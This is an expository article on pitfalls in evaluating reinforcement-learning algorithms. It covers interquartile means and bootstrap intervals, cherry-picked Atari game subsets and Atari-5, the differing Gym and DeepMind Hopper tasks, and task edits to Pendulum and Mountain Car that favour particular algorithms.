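Suppose an algorithm scores 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 50 on eight games. The mean is about 6.5, almost entirely because of one game. The median is 0.3 and depends only on the two middle scores, so the algorithm could score 0 on every game below them without changing the median. The interquartile mean averages 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 to get 0.35. Because it uses half of the data, it varies less than the median from one study to the next. For SPR, going from three runs to 100 shifted the expected median by 0.05 and the expected interquartile mean by 0.006.

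Patterson and colleagues point out that on a single task, the interquartile mean would hide rare failures like those of DQN on PuddleWorld, because it discards some of the scores. They consider it most useful across many games, where some are trivial and others nearly impossible.

Agarwal and colleagues attach an interval to the result with a *stratified bootstrap*:

1. For each game separately, draw as many runs as the study has, at random and with repeats allowed.
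2. Compute the interquartile mean of the drawn runs over all games.
3. Repeat 50,000 times.
4. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results.

Resampling runs within each game ("stratified") keeps every game's weight the same. The method works with few runs per game because it pools evidence across games. Agarwal and colleagues checked it against 200 runs of DER and found that the intervals were reliable from about ten runs but too narrow with three. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) nevertheless uses three runs for its Atari intervals, with 50,000 resamples. More resamples can't make up for having so few runs, since three runs allow only ten different combinations per game.

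The bootstrap interval also doesn't account for how the researcher chose the settings. If they chose them by looking at the same runs, the score will be inflated, and the interval won't correct for that.

The same tools weakened several published claims on other benchmarks. On six robot-control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had supposedly improved on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, one algorithm had only a 40–50% chance of beating a predecessor, although its inventors had claimed it was better.

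### Rankings that change with the length of training

Kaiser and colleagues reported that SimPLe lost its advantage with more data, and that the older algorithm PPO had caught up by 500,000 steps. Patterson and colleagues, who cite Obando-Ceron and others (2024) among their evidence, write that shortening Atari experiments dramatically changes how algorithms rank. They are unsure what Atari 100k measures. It may simply favour agents that learn aggressively, because training ends before their learning has time to become unstable.

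Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that researchers working on Atari 100k chose the wrong baselines because they assumed that the leading algorithms over long training would also lead over short training. The strongest algorithms at 200 million frames, such as C51, QR-DQN and IQN, learn a whole distribution of possible future rewards instead of a single average. Researchers therefore compared their new Atari 100k algorithms with versions of Rainbow, which includes C51.

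Korkmaz ran the older algorithms, including the 2016 dueling network, at 100,000 steps. The dueling network estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action.

| Algorithm | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| C51 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Double DQN | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| QR-DQN | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| IQN | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| DQN | 0.05 | 0.15 |

DrQ is built on the dueling network, but its inventors compared it with DER and reported an 82% gain. Korkmaz calculates that the gain over the plain dueling network is only 11%. The dueling network is 15% ahead of DrQ when the comparison uses the lower DrQ scores that Agarwal and colleagues obtained.

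She also offers a theoretical reason for the reversal. For a simplified kind of agent that uses linear functions instead of deep networks, the total reward lost while learning grows roughly as

d√K + √d × I × K,

where K is the number of episodes, d is the size of the model, and I is the error that remains however much data the model gets. Compare a small model (d = 10, I = 0.01) with a larger, more accurate one (d = 40, I = 0.001). After 10,000 episodes, the small model has lost about 1,300 and the large one about 4,100. After ten million episodes, the small model has lost about 350,000 and the large one about 190,000. Early on, the cost of fitting a large model dominates, and later the small model's inaccuracy does.

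The experiments support the argument less firmly than the median scores alone would. By mean score, Double DQN and C51 are slightly ahead of the dueling network, and Agarwal and colleagues had already shown how unstable medians are on this benchmark. To keep the comparison fair, Korkmaz ran every baseline with the hyperparameters from the DrQ paper, but those settings were chosen for an algorithm built on the dueling network. Rainbow, which includes C51, improved sharply once van Hasselt and colleagues retuned it for short training, so C51 and its relatives might also do better with their own settings.

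## Picking the tasks: subsets of Atari games

A researcher can run plenty of seeds, tune the baseline as carefully as the new algorithm, and still decide the ranking by choosing which games to include. Castro showed this by training DQN and Rainbow with five seeds per game and comparing their interquartile means, with bootstrap intervals, on several subsets of the Atari games. Most people would expect Rainbow to do better, since it builds on DQN, but the ranking changed a lot from one subset to another.

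The algorithms themselves don't have to change for this to happen. It is enough that each is better at some games than the other.

### Three games out of ten

Suppose algorithms A and B each win five games out of ten, and a paper reports only three games. There are 120 ways to choose them:

| Games A wins out of the three | Number of choices |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 |
| 0 | 10 |

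A wins at least two games in 60 of the 120 possible choices of three games, and B does so in the other 60. Three games picked at random have a one in six chance of giving a clean sweep to one algorithm or the other, but someone who has seen all ten scores can always pick three that give a clean sweep to the algorithm they prefer.

Even if algorithm A wins only three of the ten games, it still wins most of the games in 22 of the 120 possible three-game subsets.

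A larger pool gives a selective researcher more favorable subsets to choose from. If A and B each win 30 of 60 games, A wins every game in 142,506 of the possible five-game subsets. A random five-game subset would be one of these only about once in 38 tries, so readers could easily take five wins out of five as strong evidence.

### Exploration bonuses and Montezuma's Revenge

Research on exploration has concentrated on a few games for good reasons. An agent has to try unfamiliar actions to find out where the rewards are. The simplest method is *ε-greedy*, in which the agent, like the one in the maze, moves at random a fraction ε of the time. This works badly in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to a door just to leave the first room.

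An *exploration bonus* pays the agent extra for reaching unfamiliar situations. It learns from

game reward + β × bonus,

where β sets the weight of the bonus. One kind uses a *pseudo-count* N, an estimate of how often the agent has already seen something like the current screen. The bonus is 1/√N, so it falls from 1 at a count of one to 0.1 at a count of a hundred.

In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Marc Bellemare and colleagues reported that an agent with a pseudo-count exploration bonus had seen 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge after 50 million frames, while an agent without it had seen two. They called this "a strong indicator of the usefulness of pseudo-counts for exploration." Other groups then competed on the same game. It became standard to tune an exploration method on Montezuma's Revenge and test it on the other sparse-reward games that Bellemare's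 group had classed as hard to explore.

The published scores were difficult to compare because the groups used different learning algorithms and amounts of training. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2020), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, therefore put the leading methods into the same Rainbow agent and kept everything else fixed. They compared ε-greedy with four bonuses:

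- Two pseudo-count bonuses, CTS and PixelCNN, which differ in the model that estimates the counts.
- ICM, which rewards the agent for situations whose outcome it predicts badly.
- RND, which trains one network to copy the outputs of another, random network and rewards the agent where the copy is poor, a sign that the screen is new.

They also included NoisyNets, which adds noise to the agent's network instead of a bonus to its reward. They trained every agent for 200 million frames and averaged the learning curves over five runs. At each step, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action, which stops agents from succeeding by memorising a sequence of moves. As was customary, the researchers tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge.

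| Games | Result compared with ε-greedy |
|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | RND and both pseudo-count bonuses averaged close to 5,000 points, far ahead. ICM's lead was small. |
| The six other hard exploration games | No visible difference overall. ε-greedy was clearly ahead on Gravitar. |
| Five games from the original Atari training set, four of them easy to explore | CTS did worse on every game but Seaquest. RND and ICM drew level. NoisyNets improved most consistently. |
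| All 60 games | Only NoisyNets was ahead by a significant margin. The bonuses gained on a few games and lost about as much on others. |

On the whole suite, bonuses were no better than occasional random moves, and the methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse on other games. A paper that reported only the first row would make bonuses look like a large advance.

Ali Taïga and colleagues checked two other explanations. Tuning on a single game might have made the agents explore too much, so the researchers retuned CTS and RND on five other games. CTS's lead on Seaquest, one of the five, grew from 120% to 140%, but neither method improved on easy games outside the tuning set. The agents might also have needed more experience, but training for a billion frames on the hard exploration games did not help.

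The "hard exploration" label was out of date. Bellemare's group had put games on the list because DQN with ε-greedy could not learn to score well on them, but Rainbow with ε-greedy often could. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), an earlier workshop paper by the same team, suggested that progress on these games may have come from better ways of linking a reward to the actions that earned it.

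Their comparison shows that the bonus alone had little general benefit for this agent. It doesn't show how well the complete published systems perform, because it isolates the bonus. The original RND agent, for example, used other techniques that this study left out.

### An honest subset and a selected one

The exploration researchers were open about working on Montezuma's Revenge, and anyone could check their reason for choosing it. Their evidence supported a claim about that game, and the mistake was to treat that evidence as support for a claim about exploration in general.

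One good reason to use a subset is cost. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) estimated in *Atari-5* that training Rainbow once on each of 57 games takes 13,680 hours of GPU time, or $10,670 to $35,759 on a cloud service. Five seeds would cost five times as much. Of 17 algorithms with full results on the website Papers with Code, only one came from outside Google and DeepMind.

The other reason to test on a subset is that some games are more relevant to the claim. In *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), Stadie, Levine and Abbeel tested an exploration bonus on 14 Atari games. They chose games that were particularly hard for earlier methods and on which human experts did better than those methods. This rule doesn't depend on the new algorithm's scores, so someone else could apply it and get roughly the same list. It still favours the bonus,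 because it leaves out easy games, where Ali Taïga's team later found that bonuses could lower scores, so the results apply only to hard games.

Two researchers could report results on the same three games after choosing them in different ways. The first had the resources to run only three and chose them before training anything. The second ran ten and kept the three best. Their papers could contain identical scores and confidence intervals, but the first result is some guide to games that nobody ran, while the second is a poor guide even to the seven games that were run and left out. Readers have no way of knowing that the second researcher ran those seven.

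Following an earlier paper's list of games offers limited protection against cherry picking, because researchers can still choose which list to follow. Aitchison and colleagues collected six different Atari subsets from earlier work. One paper used seven games, another used five of those seven, and a third used only Q*bert, Pong and Freeway. Choosing the games before the first run solves this problem only if readers can verify when the choice was made, which a later section discusses.

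Bad faith is again only one possible explanation. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) write in *The Benchmark Lottery* that researchers often leave out unsuccessful experiments to avoid negative reviews. Someone who expects a reviewer to reject a paper over two bad games may leave those games out while still believing that the algorithm is good.

### How often the choice of tasks changes the winner

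Castro's experiment shows that a ranking can flip, and a larger study measured how often this happens. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared ten algorithms that learn from recorded behaviour instead of live play. They tuned each one heavily on each data set, usually with about 200 trials. ACT, which learns to imitate short sequences of actions, was the overall winner on the 57 data sets for continuous control, such as moving simulated robots.

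They then drew 2,000 random subsets at each of several sizes and counted how often a different algorithm came first on both of their summary measures.

| Data sets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

At 25 data sets, the rate was still about 10%. These rates are for subsets drawn at random, without trying to favour an algorithm. When the researchers searched the same random subsets for favourable ones, they found a subset of ten that ranked Decision Transformer first and a subset of 12 that ranked the algorithm BCQ first. Subsets of this size are normal: the original Decision Transformer paper used 12 combinations of environment and data set for continuous control.

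Sensible-sounding categories did not solve the problem. ACT led on data recorded from humans, BCQ on data from scripted controllers, and Decision Transformer on data from cloned policies. Omi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of algorithms in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. It averaged about 0.17 between data sources, compared with about 0.26 between random groups of the same sizes. Testing only on scripted data is a clear criterion and easy to state, but the resulting ranking is a poor guide to rankings on the other sources.

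The full set is not neutral either. Policies trained by reinforcement learning produced 32 of the 57 data sets, and a different mix might change the overall winner.

Dehghani and colleagues found the same effect in other parts of machine learning. They ranked more than 55 models on every possible choice of four of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a benchmark for language understanding. The 70 choices produced six different winners. On a benchmark of 19 image tasks, a different model did best in each of the three task categories. On 46 Atari games with recorded data, the average τ between the ranking on a single game and the ranking by median score was about 0.49. If there are no ties, this means that about one pair of algorithms in four is ordered differently in the two rankings.

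Some of these reversals are probably due to noise, since many of the language models were close variants of one another and small differences could change their order. But the same noise also affects the rankings that leaderboard readers see.

*The Benchmark Lottery* argues that an algorithm's success depends partly on whether the accepted tasks happen to suit it. The paper singles out reinforcement learning and recommender systems as fields where researchers have more freedom to choose their own tasks, which it calls "rigging the lottery". Even among papers that use the standard Atari benchmark, some cover 49 games and others 57.

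A compulsory list of tasks would take that freedom away from individual researchers and give it to whoever writes the list. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, became almost obligatory for new language models. Seven of its eight tasks involve comparing two or more pieces of text, which Dehghani and colleagues argue favours Transformers, the type of network behind most modern language models.

### Choosing a subset by statistics: Atari-5

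Aitchison's team looked for a small set of games that would predict the result of the full benchmark. They gathered published scores for 62 algorithms that had results on at least 40 games. For each possible set of five games, they fitted the formula

log(1 + median) ≈ w₁ log(1 + s₁) + … + w₅ log(1 + s₅),

where the median covers the full benchmark, s₁ to s₅ are the algorithm's human-normalised scores (in percent) on the five games, and the weights w are the same for every algorithm. The logarithms keep a few enormous scores from dominating. They chose the set that best predicted algorithms left out of the fitting, and called it Atari-5.

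| Games | R² | Typical error in the median |
|---|---|---|
| Name This Game alone | 0.864 | 27% |
| Atari-5: Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix, Q*bert | 0.984 | 10% |
| Atari-10: the same five plus Amidar, Bowling, Frostbite, Kung Fu Master, River Raid | 0.992 | 7% |
| The seven games of the original DQN paper | 0.756 | 39% |

R² is the share of the variation between algorithms that the formula captures. One well-chosen game gave a higher R² than the seven from the DQN paper. Pong, one of those seven, is almost useless as a predictor, probably because most algorithms easily reach its maximum score.

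A fixed subset with fixed weights keeps researchers from cherry-picking games, and it takes less than a tenth of the compute of the full benchmark. Researchers can also compute Atari-5 scores for old papers that reported all five games.

Aitchison and colleagues prove that no subset can preserve every ranking, because two algorithms that differ only on a game outside the subset will tie on the subset. Errors of 10% can also reverse the order of algorithms that are close. IQN's median over the full set of games is 237 and Rainbow's is 227, but Atari-5 gives them 215 and 225.

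The researchers also applied Atari-5 to a paper they had not used to fit the formula. Atari-5 underestimated the medians of all four algorithms by 13% to 26%. When the scores were expressed relative to Rainbow's, the errors fell below 10%. Atari-5 reversed the order of C51 and IQN but still supported the paper's main conclusion, that its new algorithm beat both of them and lost to Rainbow.

Atari-5 predicts scores on the hard exploration games poorly. Many algorithms score no better than random play on them, so those games barely separate one algorithm from another. Aitchison and colleagues recommend that researchers who care about exploration report results on those games separately. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another kind of benchmark. Subsets of mid-difficulty tasks preserved the full ranking best, with an average correlation of 0.94, against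 0.82 for random subsets and 0.64 for the hardest tasks alone.

Castro uses the Atari-5 games in some of his own experiments, but he objects that such subsets are still chosen to predict a single aggregate score. Even a subset that predicted the median perfectly would leave out whatever the median leaves out. In the exploration study, an average over all 60 games would show that bonuses made little difference, but not that they helped enormously on Montezuma's Revenge and hurt on other games, which is probably the most useful thing to know about them.

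He recommends analysing results game by game, asking where an algorithm gains, whether those games have something in common, and whether earlier papers found the same pattern. But with 57 games and a 5% false positive rate per game, about three games will show a "significant" difference between two identical algorithms, and an author can build an explanation around those three. A table of scores for every game at least lets readers rank the algorithms on the games that matter to them.

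## Choosing between versions of one task: the Hopper robot

Different environments can share a name, so a paper can list every task it used without explaining why it chose one version over another. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, comes in two widely used versions, and several algorithms that learn to hop in one make no progress in the other.

### Two robots called Hopper

One version of Hopper belongs to OpenAI Gym and the other to the DeepMind Control Suite. Both are collections of simulated tasks that run on the MuJoCo physics simulator. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, tested whether algorithms that succeed on one Hopper also succeed on the other. They assumed that an algorithm that does well on a benchmark should also do well on other environments with similar goals.

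The Gym Hopper is a flat figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot, joined by three motorised hinges. The DeepMind Hopper has the same goal but differs in three main ways:

| | Gym | DeepMind Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Joints the agent controls | 3 | 4, because the torso has an extra link |
| Reward at each step | A bonus for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus a small cost for large torques | Always between 0 and 1 |
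| After a fall | The episode ends | The episode continues to step 1,000, and the fallen robot earns nothing |

The last difference changes the data an untrained agent collects. If the agent falls 20 steps into each episode, 10,000 steps of training give it 500 fresh starts in Gym but only ten in the DeepMind suite, where it spends nearly all its time on the ground.

### Thirty runs in three versions

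Voelcker and colleagues compared SAC with two model-based algorithms. MBPO (Model-Based Policy Optimization) trains networks to predict the next state and reward, then trains SAC on a mixture of real and predicted steps. ALM (Aligned Latent Models) builds on DDPG. It compresses the agent's observations into a simpler representation and trains the actor on sequences predicted in that representation. SAC, MBPO and ALM were all originally tested in Gym.

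The researchers also made a third version, the Gym Hopper without the rule that a fall ends the episode. They trained 30 agents per algorithm in each version:

| Version | SAC | MBPO | ALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | Solves the task | Level with SAC or better | Level with SAC or better |
| Gym, falls do not end the episode | About the same as before | Struggles | About the same as before |
| DeepMind | Struggles | No reward | No reward |

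With 30 runs each, chance is an unlikely explanation. The settings are a more serious worry, because the researchers used the same hyperparameters everywhere. They reported that moderate tuning did not make MBPO or ALM perform well. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) did a much larger search, trying 174 variations of MBPO's settings in 441 runs on two DeepMind tasks, making the Hopper stand and making a humanoid stand. None gave consistently good results.

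The version without the fall rule tested whether that rule explains the gap. The rule seems to explain part of MBPO's poor performance, but ALM worked without it and still failed on the DeepMind Hopper. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil add that MBPO did fairly well on a two-legged walker in both suites, although falls do not end episodes in DeepMind's version. They also note that Gym's Hopper has more damping in its joints and that Gym calculates motion in smaller time steps with a more accurate method, differences that could matter.

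### A flaw that Gym concealed

The same pattern appeared beyond the Hopper. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran MBPO and ALM on six Gym tasks and 15 DeepMind tasks. MBPO consistently beat SAC in Gym, but on at least six of the DeepMind tasks it never improved on an untrained agent. Replacing its learned model with a perfect simulator helped, but MBPO still did not reliably beat SAC. They concluded that the gap was fundamental and that modern techniques could not close it.

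A year later, they closed much of it themselves in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), which traced MBPO's failure on the humanoid task partly to the scale of the rewards. MBPO trains its model to predict the next state and the reward together, and errors in quantities with large values dominate the training. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model minimises squared error. A 10% error in a state variable of size 10 adds 1 to the loss, while predicting 0 for a reward of 0.5 adds only 0.25. This imbalance led the model to predict rewards near zero. Since 95% of the data for SAC's updates came from the model, the critic learned to assign low values to all of the robot's actions.

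The researchers repaired MBPO with two changes. They rescaled states and rewards separately, and they had the model predict the next state directly instead of the change from the current one. Neither change worked well alone, but together they let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven DeepMind tasks where it had failed, while keeping its strong results in Gym.

The two remaining failures were both Hopper tasks. The DeepMind Hopper has a touch sensor whose reading jumps when the foot meets the ground, and MBPO's model predicts these jumps badly. With the sensor removed, the repaired algorithm matched SAC at standing but not at hopping, so the diagnosis does not fully explain why MBPO learns to hop in one suite but not the other.

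The flaw had been in MBPO since its publication in 2019. By late 2024 the paper had around 1,000 citations, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two studies that reported running MBPO in the DeepMind suite. Other researchers had published a successful reproduction of the original results.

### Rankings that turn around

Voelcker and colleagues note that some model-based algorithms, including TD-MPC2, do succeed on the DeepMind Hopper. TD-MPC2 learns a model of the task. To plan each step, it uses the model to predict the reward of many short action sequences, then takes the first action of a good one. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) tested the algorithm with a single set of hyperparameters on 104 tasks from four collections, which did not include Gym.

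In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) later ran TD-MPC2 and four other algorithms, including their own MR.Q, on both Hopper tasks with ten runs each. The DeepMind task they used, hopper-hop, has a maximum score of 1,000.

| Algorithm | Gym Hopper | DeepMind hopper-hop |
|---|---|---|
| TD7 | 3,511 | 87 |
| PPO | 3,022 | 10 |
| MR.Q | 2,692 | 251 |
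| DreamerV3 | 2,666 | 116 |
| TD-MPC2 | 2,081 | 425 |

Eight of the ten pairs of algorithms change order between the columns, so Kendall's τ is −0.6. The confidence intervals of the lower four algorithms overlap on the Gym task, so some of the gaps there are within the noise. The reversal of TD7 and TD-MPC2 is clear, because their intervals are far apart on both tasks.

Part of the reversal may have arisen because people tuned the algorithms on different suites. The researchers ran TD7 with settings from Gym and DreamerV3 with settings from the DeepMind suite, and each did better, relative to the other, on the suite its settings came from. This pattern is consistent with environment overfitting, and Fujimoto and colleagues complain that researchers often tailor algorithms to a single benchmark.

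Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found an even larger reversal. On the Gym Hopper, TD-MPC2 averaged 267 points and SimbaV2, which does not plan with a model, averaged 3,483. On hopper-hop, TD-MPC2 averaged 455 and SimbaV2 averaged 287. A paper that reported only the Gym Hopper would show SimbaV2 scoring 13 times as high as TD-MPC2, while one that reported only hopper-hop would show it scoring more than a third lower.

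TD-MPC2's Gym score also fell from 2,081 in the first study to 267 in the second, while its hopper-hop score barely changed. Fujimoto's team used a separate branch of the TD-MPC2 code for tasks in which an episode can end early, and Chang's team used one newer program designed to handle both kinds of task. The drop probably comes from how the programs treat early endings, though they may differ in other ways. For this algorithm, the choice of program mattered about as much on the Gym Hopper as the choice of algorithm usually does. Chang's team reports the change of program in an appendix.

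### Skills that depended on falling

The choice of Hopper can also affect what an algorithm appears to do. DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Diversity is All You Need*, learns without any reward from the task. It trains a set of behaviours, which its inventors call skills, to be as easy as possible to tell apart. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the robot's current state s and guesses which skill z is running. The agent then earns

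log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p is the probability of picking that skill at random. With 20 equally likely skills, the agent earns about 3 points per step if the discriminator is certain and correct, and nothing if it can only guess.

Eysenbach and colleagues reported that the Gym Hopper learned to balance, hop forwards and backwards, and dive. Voelcker and colleagues trained DIAYN on the DeepMind Hopper and looked at eight of its 20 skills. In nearly all of them, the robot moved into a position within the first 50 to 100 steps and held it until the episode ended. The positions were mostly distinct, which is what DIAYN's formula rewards.

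Those researchers attribute the difference to the fall rule, and the arithmetic supports this. Without the rule, a robot that falls into a recognisable position can collect 3 points a step for the remaining 950 steps, or about 2,850. In Gym, where the rule applies, a robot that falls at step 30 has earned at most 90 points and gets no more. The rule therefore rewards staying upright, and a one-legged robot has few ways to do that without moving.

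The fall rule is probably not the whole explanation. Gym's Half-Cheetah has no such rule, yet DIAYN taught it to run in both directions and do flips. Voelcker and colleagues also used their own reimplementation of DIAYN, and did not report a run on the Gym Hopper without the fall rule, which would have isolated the rule's effect. Still, the moving skills that Eysenbach and colleagues credited to the algorithm depended at least partly on the task. A reader of the original paper could hardly have guessed this, because the rule was part of Gym.

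### Atari games with the same name

Versions of the Hopper are identified by the name of their suite, but Atari games come in versions that differ only in software settings. Castro tested several of these versions by running DQN on the Atari-5 games with five seeds per setting.

Two of the settings, the frame skip and the frame stack, determine what the agent sees. The frame skip is how many frames each action lasts, and the frame stack is how many recent observations the agent receives together. Both are now usually four, so the agent's view covers 16 frames, or about a quarter of a second of play. The first Atari experiments used a frame skip of five. Both settings have a large effect on DQN's scores.

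Another setting limits which actions the agent can choose. The Atari joystick allows 18 actions, counting the fire button, but some have no separate effect in a given game, so most libraries offer a reduced set by default. In Phoenix, that set has eight actions. This may make the game easier than the original because the agent has fewer useless actions to explore.

The rule for lost lives works much like the Hopper's fall rule. If losing a life ends the episode, the agent learns that no reward follows, which gives it a strong reason to stay alive. If the episode continues, the agent loses only the reward it would have earned in the meantime. The common libraries have different defaults for this rule, so two teams could both report DQN's score on Breakout "with default settings" and have run different tasks.

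Castro's experiments on these settings used only DQN, so they show that the settings affect scores but not whether they affect the ranking of algorithms. When a team runs everything in the same library, all the algorithms get the same settings. The comparison becomes unfair if the team copies a baseline's score from a paper that used another library. Even with the same settings, the comparison can be unfair if one algorithm happens to benefit more from them.

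Researchers also choose how many times to repeat each action in robot tasks. Chang and colleagues repeated each action twice in the DeepMind suite and did not repeat actions in Gym. On a third benchmark, HumanoidBench, their own algorithm chose a new action at every step, while two of the baselines repeated each action. The reason was innocent, since MR.Q, one of those baselines, scored slightly higher with repeated actions. But it meant that the same results table compared algorithms on slightly different tasks.

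### A choice that looks like no choice

Gym and the DeepMind suite both have a hopper, a walker, a humanoid and a cheetah. Someone who runs an algorithm on both versions of each robot can choose one version of each and get 16 different sets of four standard tasks. Reporting only the set with the best results would be cherry picking. It would also have much the same effect as cherry planting, since the researcher gets a more favorable reward or fall rule without editing the task.

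Readers are unlikely to object to the choice of version. A paper on the Gym Hopper normally says that it used Gym, which most readers consider a respectable benchmark, so they have no reason to ask why the other version is missing. If the researcher accepted a library's default, the paper may not mention the setting at all.

Most researchers probably never compare the versions. They use the suite for which the code already exists, and switching to another can take a lot of work or computing time. Voelcker and colleagues left TD-MPC2 out of their experiments because adapting it to Gym might have required substantial changes. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil estimated that running the original MBPO code six times on each of six DeepMind tasks would take 104 days on one graphics processor. They wrote a faster version that took about four days, and only then could they test MBPO widely enough to see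 how often it failed.

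## Changing the task until the algorithm works: Pendulum and Mountain Car

Cherry planting goes further than choosing one version of the Hopper robot over another, because the researcher changes the task itself. Patterson and colleagues describe how a series of reasonable fixes can lead to this.

### A pendulum that DQN cannot swing up

Their example is a thought experiment about Pendulum, a standard task in which a motor has to swing a hanging rod upright and hold it there. The motor is too weak to lift the rod in one go, so the agent has to rock it back and forth first. In Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, the reward at each step is

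−(θ² + 0.1 × speed² + 0.001 × torque²),

where θ is the rod's angle from upright in radians. A rod hanging still costs the agent about 9.9 points per step, and a rod balanced upright costs nothing.

Suppose the rod always starts at the bottom. The planting could then go like this:

1. A researcher runs DQN on the task, and it does surprisingly badly.
2. The researcher tries a few changes that keep the essence of the task but make learning easier, such as random starting positions and a *cut-off*, which ends an episode after a fixed number of steps.
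3. DQN now learns, so the researcher keeps the changed version.
4. The researcher uses that version to compare DQN with other algorithms, perhaps a policy-gradient method, which adjusts its rule for choosing actions directly. DQN wins.

An agent that pushes the rod at random from the bottom will seldom bring it near the top, so it seldom learns that the top gives high reward. With a random starting angle, one episode in six begins with the rod within 30 degrees of upright. The random start helps DQN, which could not find the top by itself, much more than it helps an algorithm that could.

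The bias depends on whose score the researcher was watching, whatever the motive. Suppose the researcher tries ten changes, and each raises or lowers DQN's score by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Keeping only the changes that help DQN adds on average 0.4s per change tried, or 4s in total if the effects add up. Suppose the same changes affect a rival's score with the same spread, and the two sets of effects have a correlation of ρ. The rival then gains 4ρs, so the edits give DQN a lead of

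4(1 − ρ)s.

The edits create no lead if every change helps both algorithms equally (ρ = 1), and a lead of 4s if the effects on the two algorithms are unrelated (ρ = 0). This lead resembles maximisation bias, but rerunning with new seeds doesn't remove it, because DQN really is better on the edited task.

The current Gymnasium version of Pendulum includes both edits. It starts the rod at a random angle and speed and stops the episode after 200 steps. According to *Pendulum v1*, a documentation page for the older Gym library, the task itself has no end, and the 200-step limit comes from a wrapper that the library may add. These defaults don't show that the library's developers were cherry planting.

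### What the edits do in a corridor

A simple corridor task, where results can be calculated, shows how much such edits can matter. The corridor has 21 squares with the goal on the last one, so an agent at the closed end is 20 steps away. The only reward is at the goal, so until a simple learner finds it, the learner has no reason to prefer either direction and moves left or right with equal probability. At the closed end, it can only move forward. Each episode stops after 50 steps.

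The chance of reaching the goal from the closed end is the chance that an unrestricted random walk gets 20 squares away from its starting point, in either direction, within 50 steps. If S is the walk's position after 50 steps, this is

2 × [P(S ≥ 20) + P(S > 20)] = 2 × (0.0033 + 0.0013) ≈ 0.0092,

or about one episode in 109. The second term counts walks that reached 20 and then fell back, since each of them has a mirror image that ended beyond 20. If the episode instead starts on a random square other than the goal, the chance rises to about 0.259, or roughly one in four.

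A second learner explores systematically by always heading for squares it has not visited. From the closed end, it reaches the goal in exactly 20 steps. From a random square it may start in the wrong direction, but it never needs more than 39 steps, so it reaches the goal in every episode.

With the fixed start, the random mover has a 9% chance of finding the goal at least once in ten episodes. With random starts, the chance is 95%. The systematic explorer always finds it within ten episodes in both versions. If five agents of each kind were trained on the random-start version, a paper that reported how many found the goal within ten episodes would show a tie about 77% of the time. Any small disadvantage elsewhere, such as settings tuned for another task, could then make the better explorer look worse.

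The two edits also interact, as the average number of steps before an agent first reaches the goal shows:

| Version of the corridor | Random mover | Systematic explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed start, no cut-off | 400 | 20 |
| Fixed start, 50-step cut-off | about 5,400 | 20 |
| Random starts, no cut-off | about 280 | 20 |
| Random starts, 50-step cut-off | about 160 | 20 |

The cut-off alone makes the task much harder for an agent that moves at random, because it keeps sending the agent back to the far end. The cut-off helps when combined with random starts, because a stuck agent gets a new and possibly better position. A researcher who tried the cut-off before random starts would probably have dropped it.

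Experiments with neural-network agents support the same conclusion. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested several well-known algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games without ordinary episodes. The algorithms' performance could depend heavily on whether the task returned the agent to a starting state at preset moments, which helped agents escape traps and left them with fewer situations to learn about. All the algorithms did reasonably well with these preset resets, but the task was generally harder when the agent had to decide when to reset. Most of the algorithms' settings came from tasks with ordinary episodes, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

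### Mountain Car since 1990

The Pendulum example is hypothetical, but Mountain Car went through a comparable change in public. The task goes back to Moore's 1990 doctoral thesis, *Efficient memory-based learning for robot control*, which describes a controller that stores all its experiences and predicts the effect of an action from the closest one. According to Patterson and colleagues, Moore's task was called Puck on a Hill and had continuous actions and a special reward for reaching the goal.

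Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, later changed the hill to a cosine curve, limited the car to a few fixed actions and set the reward to −1 per step. Their version was the standard for more than 20 years.

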